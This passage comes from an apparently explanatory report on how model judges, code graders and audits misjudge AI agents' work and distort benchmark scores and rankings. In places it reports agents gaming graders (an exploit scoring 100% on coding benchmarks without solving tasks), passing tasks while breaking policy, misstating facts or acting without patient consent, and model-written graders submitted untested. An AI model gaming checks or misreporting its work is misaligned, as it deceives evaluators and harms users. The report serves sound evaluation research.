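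Gains were also larger for Sudoku, logic puzzles and school mathematics than for questions about facts. Checking a finished Sudoku grid is much easier than filling one in, but a verifier that doesn't know a fact has no easier way to check it.

### Why a different family isn't enough

Andrade and colleagues' conclusion seems to conflict with this. They found agreement bias in judges from every model family and said that choosing a verifier different from the agent is not enough.

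Their VisualWebArena results allow a direct comparison because the same Gemini 2.5 Flash agent produced all the runs. As a judge without extended reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash approved 53% of the agent's failed runs. Among judges from other families that also worked without extended reasoning, GPT-4.1 approved 48%, two Qwen3 models approved 51% and 53%, and Llama 4 Maverick approved 58%. The judge's family made little difference among these models, but its strength mattered much more. GPT-5 with reasoning approved 29% of the failed runs, while GPT-4.1 mini approved 69%.

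The two studies may disagree because they gave their verifiers different material. Lu, Teehan and colleagues gave theirs a written solution, and a verifier may accept a familiar line of argument too easily. Andrade and colleagues gave their judges screenshots and clicks without the agent's reasoning, so the judges had less to recognise as their own. Neither study tested this explanation.

The results also appear compatible. A verifier from another model family can be better than self-checking and still approve a large share of incorrect work, because it may also be biased towards approval and because capable models share many errors, whoever built them. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, so the advantage of using a verifier from another family may shrink.

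For the same reason, a panel of judges provides less independent evidence than its size suggests. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models, acting as judges, provided the equivalent of only about two independent votes. Under a standard formula, *n* votes with an average correlation of *r* are equivalent to *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) independent votes, so a correlation of 0.44 would reduce nine votes to about two. More sophisticated ways of combining the nine verdicts recovered at most 11% of the difference between the panel and nine independent judges.

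Models from different families can also agree on a wrong answer with high confidence. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions, and all four were wrong on six of them. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model chose the same wrong answer, both tended to be highly confident in it. The sample is too small to show that their wrong answers matched more often than chance would predict.

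### Verifiers that lean towards rejection

Gupta and Joshi conclude that most model-based verifiers lean towards accepting answers, but their survey includes a clear exception. On a set of 500 maths problems, AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model (a model trained to score answers), passed only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. A language model acting as verifier on the same problems passed 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones.

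These rates give balanced accuracies of 75% and 79%, so the two differ much more in which kind of error they make than in how well they tell right from wrong overall. The comparison is loose because the rates come from different test sets. The wrong answers in AceMath's test were artificially corrupted, which may have made them easier to spot. A reward model's error rates also depend on the score chosen as the passing mark.

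Recent general-purpose models can be just as strict, as the four in the November 2026 retest on AgentRewardBench were. The newest judge in Andrade and colleagues' study was GPT-5, so we would need to test current models before applying the 22% to 66% range to them.

Gupta and Joshi argue that whether a verifier tends to wrongly accept or wrongly reject work depends on what it checks and who built it, and that the type of verifier predicts this poorly. The instructions can matter just as much. In Im's customer-service tests, adding the company's policy to them made GPT-5.6 Sol reject most of the correct work.

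## Are checks written as code safer than a model's judgement?

Confident wording can't affect most code graders, and in direct comparisons with model judges, code graders have matched human verdicts more often or accepted less failed work. But a code grader checks only what its author thought to check, and it may reject correct work that takes an unexpected form.

*OpenComputer* used a code grader and a model judge to apply the same checklist to 120 desktop runs. The code grader matched the human verdict on 113 runs, and the model judge matched it on 95. The code grader could inspect the application's state directly, while the judge had to infer it from part of the evidence.

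On the web runs in AgentRewardBench, the code graders rejected correct runs more often than they passed failed ones. Lù and colleagues compared the benchmarks' own rule-based graders with expert labels and found 83.8% precision but only 55.9% recall. Those figures imply that the rules passed about 4% of failed runs and rejected about 44% of correct ones, compared with 13% and 17% for the GPT-4o judge. Despite making fewer false accepts, the rules had lower balanced accuracy than the judge, at 76% compared with 85%.

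Many of the rejections came from trivial differences. One task asked for the closest national park to the largest city in Maine. An agent named Acadia National Park in a full sentence, and the grader failed it because the answer wasn't exactly "Acadia National Park". According to Xue and colleagues, the rules accepted 91.9% of correct runs on WorkArena but 38.5% on WorkArena++, which has longer tasks.

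### How code graders decide

Most code graders for agents use one or more of these checks.

| Check | How it decides | Wrong work it can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | Runs the program the agent changed and compares its behaviour with expected results | A patch that omits or breaks something no test covers |
| State comparison | Compares the final database or files with those a reference solution produces | A run that did nothing, if the correct final state is the same as the initial one |
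| Expected actions | Looks for particular tool calls and arguments | A run that makes the right calls but also does something harmful |
| Text match | Searches the agent's messages for required information | A message that contains the right figure in a false statement |

A grader can also pass a near miss, a wrong solution that differs from a correct one by a single step or value. If a booking task requires two bags and the grader compares only the flights, a booking with one bag will pass.

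These gaps produce more consistent errors than a model judge does. A judge may catch an error in one run and miss it in the next, but a code grader that doesn't check the number of bags will pass every booking with the wrong number. Once someone finds the gap, though, they can usually fix it with a few lines of code.

Agents can also exploit such gaps deliberately, and one exploit that solved no tasks scored 100% on three coding benchmarks.

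### Testing a grader with known solutions

A person can read a grader's code and suspect a defect, but running a solution of known quality will confirm it. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, used this method to audit the official graders of several benchmarks. For each customer-service task in τ²-bench, they built four kinds of solution:

- the reference solution, which must pass
- an empty run that does nothing, which must fail
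- near misses, made by removing one step or changing one argument to a neighbouring value, which must fail
- harmless variants, such as the reference solution with an extra read-only lookup, which must pass

They also deleted individual checks from the grader to see whether the set of solutions would reveal the deletion. When a verdict differed from the expected one, they investigated by hand whether the grader or the test solution was at fault.

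On 89 of the 146 airline and banking tasks, the grader judged every solution correctly. The other 57 lacked what Zhang, Bai and colleagues call full power. On 33 of these, the grader rejected the empty run but accepted at least one near miss, and it rejected 53% of near misses on average. Across all tasks where the grader rejected the empty run, including the 89 with no errors, it accepted about 13% of near misses.

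The remaining 24 are airline tasks where the reference solution leaves the database unchanged, usually because the agent only needs to look something up or refuse a request. An empty run also leaves it unchanged, so it passes the database comparison. On 23 of the 24, the grader didn't check the agent's messages either, so the empty run got full marks. The grader can still fail an agent that makes a forbidden change on these tasks, but it gives the same score to a correct refusal, silence and a false explanation.

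The audit found defects elsewhere too. The table counts tasks with at least one defect that the researchers confirmed by running a solution.

| Benchmark | Tasks tested | Tasks with a confirmed defect | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 146 | 57 | The grader passed near misses or an untouched database |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 106 | 36 | The grader gave full marks to the reference patch with one block of changes removed |
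| Agents' Last Exam (professional tasks) | 82 | 27 | The grader accepted a wrong solution or rejected a correct one |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line tasks) | 33 | 6 | The tests passed a solution with damaged output |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 39 | 3 | The tests passed a solution with damaged output |

These figures are shares of tasks, not false-accept rates, which would also depend on how often real agents make the mistakes each grader misses. The DeepSWE figure also assumes that every block of the reference patch was necessary.

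Agents' Last Exam shows how much a grader can overlook. In one task, the agent must assign transactions to customers, but the grader compares only five totals. A solution that assigned every transaction to "unknown customer" got full marks. In another task, the agent must list the genes that differ between two groups, but the grader ignores any genes wrongly included. A third grader was too strict and gave zero to a solution written in the standard syntax of a job scheduler.

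To find these defects, a model read about 43,000 lines of grading code and suggested wrong solutions that each grader might pass and correct ones it might reject. A second model tried to refute each suspected defect, and 158 of 723 survived. The researchers tested 70 of these by running solutions, which confirmed 36 and refuted 2. Nearly all the others were inconclusive because the reference solution didn't get full marks in the test environment. The number of affected tasks rises from 27 to 62 if defects that survived refutation but weren't confirmed are included.

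On Terminal-Bench, the tests accepted 44 solutions that the researchers had made by cutting short the reference script or damaging its output. Hand checks showed that 34 of these still met every requirement, for example because the cut had removed only a message printed to the screen. Counting all 44 as false accepts would have greatly exaggerated the problem.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues ran a similar test on MCP-Atlas, a benchmark whose 500 tasks share one model judge. The judge changed its verdict on 72 tasks when given identical input twice, and it rejected a correct paraphrase of the reference answer on 47. Its instructions allow numbers to be up to 5% off, a limit that a program would have applied correctly every time, but on 100 tasks the judge failed an answer that was 4% off, and on 40 it passed one that was 6% off.

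Yin and colleagues found similar defects when they screened existing graders for VerifierBench. They dropped 45 tasks, including all 37 from Terminal-Bench. Of the Terminal-Bench graders, 35 counted skipped tests as passes, one treated a browser's failure to start as proof that a web page had shown no alert, and one gave opposite verdicts on the same solution. Three SWE-bench tasks had an error in the program that read the test results, so a patch that changed nothing could get full credit. The other five tasks had answer keys that contradicted their own rules about optional arguments.

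### Are official graders too lenient or too strict?

Most of the defects in the Veritas audit made graders too lenient. In Agents' Last Exam, 91 of the 158 suspected defects that survived refutation made the grader too lenient, and 29 made it too strict. On τ²-bench, no grader rejected a harmless variant, but the variants were nearly identical to the reference solution, so the test was unlikely to detect a grader that rejects a different but valid approach.

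OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) examined SWE-Bench Pro, a set of 731 programming tasks, partly by studying why models had failed them. It estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Many tests failed working code because they required implementation details that the instructions never mentioned. Reviewers chose low test coverage, which lets incomplete fixes pass, as the main issue in only 9.4% of tasks, and a separate review with AI agents put the figure at 4.1%.

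An audit that starts from failed attempts will find more graders that are too strict, while one that starts from damaged solutions will find more that are too lenient, so neither can show which error is more common overall.

Adding tests can replace false accepts with false rejects. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the tests for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug-fixing tasks that people had already screened, and retested patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents on the benchmark's leaderboard. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed, or about 20%, according to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), a review of such studies.

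The first version of those tests could reject valid patches, because some tests in 53 of the 500 tasks required behaviour specific to the reference patch. The researchers revised or removed these tests before the main evaluation, but some of the 2,184 rejected patches may still have been correct. *UTBoost* (2025), an earlier project, identified 169 wrong patches that had passed on the same benchmark by adding tests and correcting the program that reads the results. The two totals aren't comparable because the projects tested different patches with different tests.

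### Graders written by models

Writing a grader for every task is expensive, so developers increasingly ask models to do it. For VerifierBench, Yin and colleagues gave 19 models the instructions and environment for 222 tasks, but no reference solutions. Each model wrote one grader per task, and the researchers ran these graders on hidden correct and wrong solutions.

The graders rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of the wrong solutions, depending on the model, but accepted only 21.1% to 70.2% of the correct ones. The table shows six of the models, with balanced accuracy calculated from the two rates.

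| Model that wrote the graders | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 94.6% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7% | 86.3% | 77% |
| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 83.2% | 77% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 56.5% | 96.3% | 76% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.5% | 79.2% | 72% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 21.1% | 89.5% | 55% |

Many graders rejected every solution they received. In detailed records for nine of the models, these graders caused 87.9% to 96.0% of all false rejects. They also inflate a model's average rate of rejecting wrong solutions.

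This effect was large in a separate set of runs with GPT-6 Astra. In one setting, its graders rejected 95.0% of wrong solutions and accepted 64.0% of correct ones, but 75 of the 222 graders rejected everything, while most of the others worked fairly well. Without those 75, the average false-accept rate would be about 8% instead of 5%, and the graders would accept about 97% of correct solutions.

As graders, the 19 models accepted an average of 79% of correct solutions when they only had to check tool calls, but 40% for code changes and 28% for tasks about environment state. On the tool-call tasks, eight models were better at accepting correct solutions than at rejecting wrong ones.

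Yin and colleagues traced some of the false rejects to conditions that the model had invented. In a banking task, GPT-6 Astra listed the tools an agent could use but left out a permitted lookup of the customer's dispute history, so its grader rejected all nine correct solutions, each of which used that lookup. In a retail task, a grader identified office items from a list of keywords that didn't include headphones, so it expected two items instead of three.

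The models could test their graders before submitting them, but this didn't always help. Yin and colleagues examined 16 graders with invented conditions. The model had tested eight of them only on solutions that happened to satisfy the condition. For the other eight, no correct solution had passed during testing, but the model submitted the grader anyway.

Running each grader on one known correct solution would expose any grader that rejects everything. A second correct solution that takes a different approach could expose narrower mistakes. But for a new task, someone has to produce those solutions first.

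Veritas, the system that Zhang, Bai and colleagues' paper is named after, is meant to improve the graders by giving a coding agent better guidance. The agent gets an exact description of the evidence the grader will see, a searchable library of 19,603 domain rules, and nine principles for writing graders. One instruction is that the conversation can't override the database when the database can show whether a requirement was met.

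In one banking task, the agent had to verify a customer's identity. The researchers took a correct run and removed the call that recorded the verification. A grader written without Veritas's guidance still passed the run because the customer had mentioned a date of birth. The Veritas grader looked for the database record and rejected the run.

When all the agents used the same model, GLM-5.2, Veritas's graders agreed with τ²-bench's official graders at a kappa of 0.79, compared with 0.73 for the best of seven other coding agents. That lead may be due to chance, since two runs of the second-placed agent differed by 0.08. On Terminal-Bench, Veritas's graders rejected 97% of untouched environments but accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. When the researchers removed the principles for writing graders, kappa on τ²-bench fell to 0.25, largely because the graders then included extra checks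 that rejected correct work.

Official graders may avoid this extreme strictness because the people who write them usually have a reference solution and can make sure it passes. A model writing a grader from the instructions alone has to guess what correct work will look like.

### When the grader never runs

A sound grader can still produce a wrong score if the software around it fails. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, recalculated results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which publishes full records of its runs. HAL had tested nine models on the airline tasks of τ-bench in two agent designs: Tool-Calling, built for the benchmark, and Generalist, built for many kinds of task. On the 41 tasks that involve the database, Generalist scored 13 points lower than Tool-Calling.

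The benchmark runs its grader only when an episode formally ends, which happens when the agent calls a tool that ends it, such as a transfer to a human, or when the simulated customer sends a stop signal. Generalist often sent a closing message and quit, so neither happened, and HAL's software stored the ungraded episode as a failure. The grader ran on 98% of Tool-Calling's episodes but only 51% of Generalist's.

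Liu replayed the agent's actions in the ungraded episodes and graded them by the benchmark's own rule. Generalist's success rate rose from 30% to 43% while Tool-Calling's barely changed, which closed the gap between the two.

Most of that gain came from tasks where the reference solution only reads the database, so the rule passes any episode that leaves the data unchanged. The two designs' corrected scores are equally good under this rule, but some of the passes may still be false accepts. The evidence is stronger on tasks that require changing the database, where Generalist's rate rose from 28% to 33%. In all 23 ungraded episodes that passed on those tasks, the agent had made the required change, but the leaderboard had recorded the episode as a failure.

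HAL's maintainers reproduced the problem and added a warning to the leaderboard about five weeks after Liu reported it. Liu recommends that leaderboards publish the share of episodes that reached the grader. Readers who saw a score reported as "30%, with 51% graded" would have known that something was wrong.

Liu found another such error in τ²-bench's program for regrading old runs. The program misread the type of four telecom files and rebuilt the environment without the customer's tools. The files' scores fell by 59 to 82 points, but it still printed a result. A model judge depends on similar software to collect transcripts and store verdicts, so replacing the code grader with a model wouldn't remove this risk.

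### Correct results reached by breaking the rules

Graders that check only the final result can pass runs in which the agent broke rules along the way. A comparison of database states can catch a forbidden change, as Im's simple rule did, but it can't show whether the agent asked for permission first or told the customer the truth.

*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) re-examined τ-bench runs by three agents. It counted a success only if the agent also followed company policy, described the policy and the data accurately, did what it said it had done, respected the customer's wishes and answered every question.

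| Agent | Retail: official success rate | Retail: with these conditions | Airline: official success rate | Airline: with these conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the official successes broke at least one condition. Only some of these involved a forbidden action. In the airline successes that Cao and colleagues checked by hand, policy breaches made up 24% to 35% of the violations, depending on the agent. Many of the other violations were false statements, such as an invented rule or a wrong refund amount. The method counts a minor misstatement and an unauthorised cancellation equally, so the lower success rates don't measure how much harm the agents would have done.

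A model judge, GPT-5, identified the violations, so these results are also subject to a model's errors of judgement. Cao and colleagues reviewed all 131 airline successes it flagged and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them, but that review couldn't catch violations the judge had missed. GPT-5 also judged its own runs, and models tend to be lenient towards their own mistakes, so its lead over the other two agents may be overstated.

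Two other studies found the same problem. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 τ²-bench runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that had perfect scores and found at least one procedural violation in 48. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tests agents that act on behalf of patients. The agents achieved every required outcome in 921 of 1,974 runs, but broke a rule in 254 of those 921. In 164 of the 254, the agent lacked a necessary permission, most often the patient's consent. The share of successful runs with a violation rose from 11% in the easiest cases to 45% in the hardest.

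Whether these runs are false accepts depends on what the benchmark claims to measure. The grader was right to pass them if a pass means only that the database is correct, but many of the passes are wrong if a company reads the score as the share of customers an agent would serve properly.

### Would maintainers merge code that passes the tests?

Software maintainers apply a similar higher standard, because they also care whether code is readable and fits the rest of the project. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers from three open-source projects review 296 AI-written patches for tasks in SWE-bench Verified. METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written each patch.

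The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore scaled the AI results so that 68% counted as 100%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The models' average success rate was 24 percentage points lower by the maintainers' standard than by the tests, or 35 points lower without the scaling.

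Some of the rejected patches were false accepts in the ordinary sense, because they left the bug unfixed or broke other code. Maintainers rejected others for poor code quality, which the tests weren't meant to measure. The agents also had no chance to respond to feedback, as a human contributor normally would. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current agents may do better.

The tests rarely rejected valid patches in this sample. Maintainers reviewed 31 failed patches from 27 tasks and found valid patches for only one task.

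## How do false accepts change benchmark scores and rankings?

A verifier that passes failed work raises most agents' scores, and if it treats all agents alike, it raises the weakest agents' scores the most. The effect depends on the agent's true success rate *s*, the share of correct work that the verifier accepts, *a* (its recall), and its false-accept rate *f*. The reported score *r* is the correct work it accepts plus the failed work it accepts:

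*r* = *a* × *s* + *f* × (1 − *s*)

Suppose an agent solves 30% of tasks, and the verifier accepts 95% of correct solutions and 40% of incorrect ones. Correct solutions contribute 0.95 × 30% = 28.5% to the score, and incorrect ones contribute 0.40 × 70% = 28%. The reported score is 56.5%, nearly twice the true rate, and about half of the accepted solutions are wrong. If the agent solves 80% of tasks, the same verifier produces a score of 76% + 8% = 84%, only four percentage points too high.

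| True success rate | Reported score | Error in the score | Share of passes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45.5% | +35.5 points | 79% |
| 30% | 56.5% | +26.5 points | 50% |
| 80% | 84.0% | +4.0 points | 10% |
| 95% | 92.3% | −2.8 points | 2% |

With this verifier, an agent that fails every task still scores 40%, and a perfect agent scores 95%. Scores are too high for agents with a true success rate below about 89% and too low for agents above it.

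TeamBench's verifiers had similar error rates. They accepted 93.4% of correct work and 49.4% of failed work, and the teams succeeded 28.2% of the time, so the formula gives 62%, the share of submissions the verifiers approved. Anyone who knows *a* and *f* can also estimate *s* by solving the formula for it, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes.

### Equal error rates shrink the gap between agents

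If a verifier has the same error rates for two agents, the gap between their reported scores is the true gap multiplied by *a* − *f*. In the example above, *a* − *f* is 0.55, so the 50-point gap between the 30% agent and the 80% agent shrinks to 27.5 points.

This is the main reason Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy for choosing a judge. The quantity *a* − *f* equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, so the judge with the highest balanced accuracy preserves the largest share of any true gap. They simulated 100,000 evaluations, each with three candidate judges and five models to rank. Choosing the judge with the highest balanced accuracy gave the best available ranking 75% of the time, compared with 68% for accuracy and 62% for F1, which combines precision and recall. Each simulated judge's error rates were the same for all five models, so the simulation doesn't cover judges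 that favour some models over others.

A smaller gap keeps the true order as long as *a* is greater than *f*, but chance can more easily obscure that order. Suppose two agents have true success rates of 50% and 40%, and each is tested on 200 tasks. With perfect grading, the 10-point gap is about twice its standard error, which is roughly the usual threshold for statistical significance. With the example verifier, the agents score 67.5% and 62%, so the gap shrinks to 5.5 points while the standard error barely changes. The benchmark would need about three times as many tasks to separate the agents as well as perfect grading does.

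Model judges' rankings are least reliable for agents with similar pass rates. In *GAUGE* (2026), model judges rated 25 agents on conversations with simulated users. Across all 25, the ratings had rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.94 with the agents' verifiable pass rates. Among the top 11, which had similar pass rates, the correlations fell to between 0.25 and 0.51, and none was statistically significant. Two stronger judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, did no better than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of the drop in correlation is probably unavoidable, since any grader has trouble ranking nearly equal agents.

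### Unequal error rates can reverse a ranking

Now suppose the verifier accepts 95% of correct work from both agents, but 20% of the better agent's failures and 40% of the other's.

| | True success rate | False-accept rate | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 50% | 20% | 57.5% |
| Agent B | 40% | 40% | 62.0% |

Agent B now appears to lead by 4.5 points. If the verifier's error rates for Agent A had matched those for Agent B, Agent A would have led by 5.5 points. But the verifier's false-accept rate is 20 percentage points lower for Agent A, and half of Agent A's runs fail, so its score drops by 10 points. A difference of 11 percentage points in the false-accept rate would have produced a tie.

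If the verifier instead accepted 40% of Agent A's failures and 20% of Agent B's, the scores would be 67.5% and 50%, and Agent A's true lead of 10 points would appear to be 17.5.

The evidence on coding agents points to this second pattern. Li had three judges assess patches from 35 versions of one coding agent on 250 tasks, with the benchmark's tests as the reference. Across versions, the false-accept rate ranged from 2% to 69% for GPT-6 Sol and from 7.5% to 95% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The judges passed more of the stronger versions' failures on the same tasks. The rank correlation between a version's success rate and this leniency averaged 0.82.

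Weaker agents produce more incorrect solutions that a verifier could accept, but the verifier may accept a larger share of a stronger agent's failures. The larger of these two effects determines which agent's score rises more.

Errors in the tests could explain some of the pattern. If the tests wrongly fail a few correct patches, those patches make up a larger share of a strong agent's apparent failures than of a weak agent's, and when a judge correctly accepts them, they are counted as false accepts.

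To see how this affects decisions, Li compared 20 pairs of successive versions, chosen before the judges ran, with each of three judges, giving 60 comparisons. On average, the judges overstated the newer version's gain by 2.8 points. Unequal error rates increased the measured gain by 6.8 points, and the shrinking of the gap reduced it by about 4 points.

In eight of the 60 comparisons, the judge's result showed a statistically significant improvement but the tests' result was inconclusive. Two of the eight involved the same update to an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5. After the update, the agent's test score fell by 0.4 points, but its score rose by 8.0 points with GPT-5 mini as the judge and by 9.6 with GPT-6 Sol. In three other comparisons, the judge missed an improvement that the tests established.

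The judge and the tests often disagreed about which version was better, but these reversals were mostly unimportant. There were 11, and in none were both results statistically significant. A simulated judge whose errors didn't depend on the agent produced about as many reversals, because half of the true differences were under five points. For a developer deciding whether to release a new version, the larger risk seems to be false confidence in a small or nonexistent improvement.

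Grading errors can also reverse larger gaps. On τ-bench, one judge reversed a nine-point gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet because it penalised a procedural habit that the benchmark's scoring ignores. On AgentRewardBench, the rule-based graders reversed a nine-point gap between the GPT-4o and Qwen agents, so reversals can happen even when code replaces a model judge.

### Three web benchmarks rescored

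Rosset and colleagues used their Universal Verifier to rescore two agents, Fara-7B and a larger agent built on GPT-5, on three web benchmarks. The false-accept rates below are for each benchmark's own verifier, measured against the Universal Verifier's outcome verdicts.

| Benchmark | Agent | Runs | Original score | Universal Verifier's score | Drop | Original verifier's false-accept rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
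| WebVoyager | Fara-7B | 594 | 74.6% | 37.9% | 36.7 points | 60% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5 | 593 | 90.6% | 71.0% | 19.6 points | 72% |
| Online-Mind2Web | Fara-7B | 298 | 32.2% | 15.8% | 16.4 points | 23% |
| Online-Mind2Web | GPT-5 | 276 | 62.0% | 48.6% | 13.4 points | 49% |
| WebTailBench | Fara-7B | 599 | 39.6% | 23.2% | 16.4 points | 25% |
| WebTailBench | GPT-5 | 597 | 62.5% | 39.9% | 22.6 points | 49% |

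GPT-5 leads on all three benchmarks under either verifier, but the size of its lead changes. On WebVoyager, the lead grows from 16.0 to 33.1 points because the original verifier had greatly inflated Fara-7B's score. On Online-Mind2Web, it grows only from 29.8 to 32.8 points.

On WebTailBench, GPT-5's lead shrinks from 22.9 points under the original verifier to 16.7. The original verifier passed about twice as large a share of GPT-5's failures as of Fara-7B's, so GPT-5 gained more from false accepts even though it failed less often. If the verifier's error rates on GPT-5 had matched its error rates on Fara-7B, it would have shown a lead of about 10 points. The original verifier had a higher false-accept rate for GPT-5 on all three benchmarks, the same pattern Li found with coding agents.

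The drops usually overstate how inflated the original scores were, because the Universal Verifier's own scores tend to be too low. Judged against human labels, it rejected 32% of successful runs in the WebTailBench sample and 31% in the Online-Mind2Web sample, but passed only 1% and 8% of failed runs.

If the Universal Verifier's measured error rates held across all the WebTailBench runs, its score of 23.2% for Fara-7B would imply a true success rate of about 33%. The original verifier's score of 39.6% would then be about 6 or 7 points too high, rather than the full 16 points between the two scores. On Online-Mind2Web, by contrast, Fara-7B succeeds so rarely that the Universal Verifier's false accepts roughly offset the successes it rejects, which leaves its score close to the true rate.

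Even the 31% figure for Online-Mind2Web may be too favourable to the Universal Verifier, because it is based on labels that annotators gave after seeing the verifier's output. The verifier had rejected 62% of the runs that annotators initially judged successful.

These error rates also can't apply everywhere. The Universal Verifier gave GPT-5 a score of 71% on WebVoyager, which would be impossible if it accepted only 68% or 69% of correct work and an even smaller share of failed work, so it must have accepted more of the correct work there. Both human-labelled samples contained only Fara-7B's runs, and neither came from WebVoyager. The direction of the WebVoyager result is credible, since the human labels also showed that WebVoyager's judge was lenient, but the exact size of the inflation is uncertain.

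The WebTailBench results also show why matching scores are weak evidence that two verifiers agree. The Universal Verifier, which judges process separately from outcome, found that Fara-7B succeeded on process in 39.6% of runs, the same score the original verifier gave. But the original verifier had passed 20% of the runs that failed on process and rejected 30% of those that succeeded, and the two kinds of error happened to cancel out in the total.

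### Retries produce more accepted work, but it isn't more reliable

Many systems let an agent retry until a verifier accepts its work. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out in *Inference Scaling fLaws* (2024) that no number of retries can remove the verifier's false accepts.

On each attempt at a task, the verifier accepts correct work with probability *a* × *s*, accepts wrong work with probability *f* × (1 − *s*), and otherwise rejects the attempt. If the attempts are independent, a rejection returns the system to where it started. The chance that the accepted result is correct is therefore the same on the first attempt as on the hundredth:

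*a* × *s* ÷ *r*

This is the verifier's precision. For the agent with a 30% success rate, it is 0.285 ÷ 0.565, or about 50%.

With one attempt per task, the verifier accepts a correct solution on 28.5% of tasks and a wrong one on 28.0%, for a total of 56.5%. With up to five attempts, it accepts a correct solution on 49.6% of tasks and a wrong one on 48.8%, for a total of 98.4%. Retries therefore increase accepted wrong work almost as much as correct work. If the same verifier also grades the benchmark, the reported score with up to five attempts is 98.4%.

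Stroebl and colleagues tested this on two sets of short programming problems. They used the ordinary unit tests as the verifier and a larger set of hidden tests as the reference. Accepted solutions from weaker models were wrong more often. In many cases, a weaker model with unlimited attempts still couldn't match a single attempt by a sufficiently strong model. A benchmark that used the ordinary tests both to select solutions and to score them would have counted the wrong solutions as correct.

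Precision stays constant across attempts on a single task, or on tasks that are equally difficult. On a real benchmark, the agent finishes most easy tasks in its first few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where wrong solutions are more common. The share of accepted solutions that are wrong therefore rises with the number of attempts.

Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a model based on Llama 3.1 8B's results. It solves 87% of attempts on easy tasks, which are 58% of the total, and 13% of attempts on hard ones. The tests accept every correct solution and 25% of wrong ones. With those values:

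- Of the solutions accepted on the first attempt, 16% are wrong.
- Of those accepted on the second, 42% are wrong.
- Of those accepted on the third, 58% are wrong.

With unlimited attempts, 28% of accepted solutions would be wrong. If a wrong solution does as much harm as a correct one does good, the system should stop after two attempts, even if further attempts use no resources. If a wrong solution does ten times as much harm, the system shouldn't use this model at all.

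An agent's attempts may not be independent. If the verifier explains its rejection, the agent may fix the mistake, which raises its chance of success on the next attempt. The agent may also learn how to get its work accepted without fixing the mistake.

### Several checks help only if their errors differ

Another approach is to check each result several times and accept it only if every check passes. If the checks are independent, *t* of them reduce the false-accept rate from *f* to *f*ᵗ, but they also reduce the acceptance rate for correct work from *a* to *a*ᵗ. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) works out the resulting error rates and costs, and shows that adding independent checks makes accepted work more reliable whenever *f* is lower than *a*.

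The table uses the earlier example of an agent with a 30% success rate. The last column shows the results if one failed run in five passes every check and each check accepts the other failed runs 25% of the time. A single check still accepts 40% of failed runs on average.

| Checks that must all pass | False-accept rate, independent checks | False-reject rate | Reported score, independent checks | Share of passes that are wrong, independent checks | Share of passes that are wrong, shared errors |
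|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 5% | 56.5% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 16% | 10% | 38% | 29% | 39% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 14% | 30% | 15% | 37% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 23% | 24% | 3% | 38% |

Three independent checks would cut the share of passes that are wrong from 50% to 15%. The reported score would then match the true success rate of 30%, even though the verifier would still pass some wrong solutions and reject some correct ones. Five checks would nearly eliminate wrong passes but would reject almost a quarter of correct work. If the agent retried until something passed, it would need about four attempts for each accepted result instead of two, and about 21 checks if every attempt received all five. Zhao and colleagues note that stopping at the first rejection avoids some of those checks without changing which results pass.

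Shared errors remove most of the benefit of adding checks. In the last column, the second check catches some of the ordinary failures, leaving little for later checks to catch. Runs whose errors every check misses still pass, while each new check rejects a little more correct work, so by the fifth check the share of passes that are wrong has begun to rise again. Zhao and colleagues allow for this in a more general version of their result, in which some wrong answers pass more easily than others and the error rate need not keep falling.

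Models from different families share many of their mistakes, so using different models for the checks doesn't guarantee independence. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Nine independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right about 99.99% of the time when they agreed.

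The reference labels in that study were the majority vote of 100 human annotators, and people disagreed on many of the items. Some of the shared "errors" may therefore have been defensible answers, and the figure could be different for agent runs. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) also found strong dependence between judges when they compared pairs of responses. Agreement among all ten judges provided only about as much evidence as agreement among three or four independent ones.

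## Can a score be corrected when the verifier's error rates are known?

Yes, provided that the error rates hold for the runs behind the score. Solving the earlier score formula for the agent's true success rate *s* gives

*s* = (*r* − *f*) ÷ (*a* − *f*)

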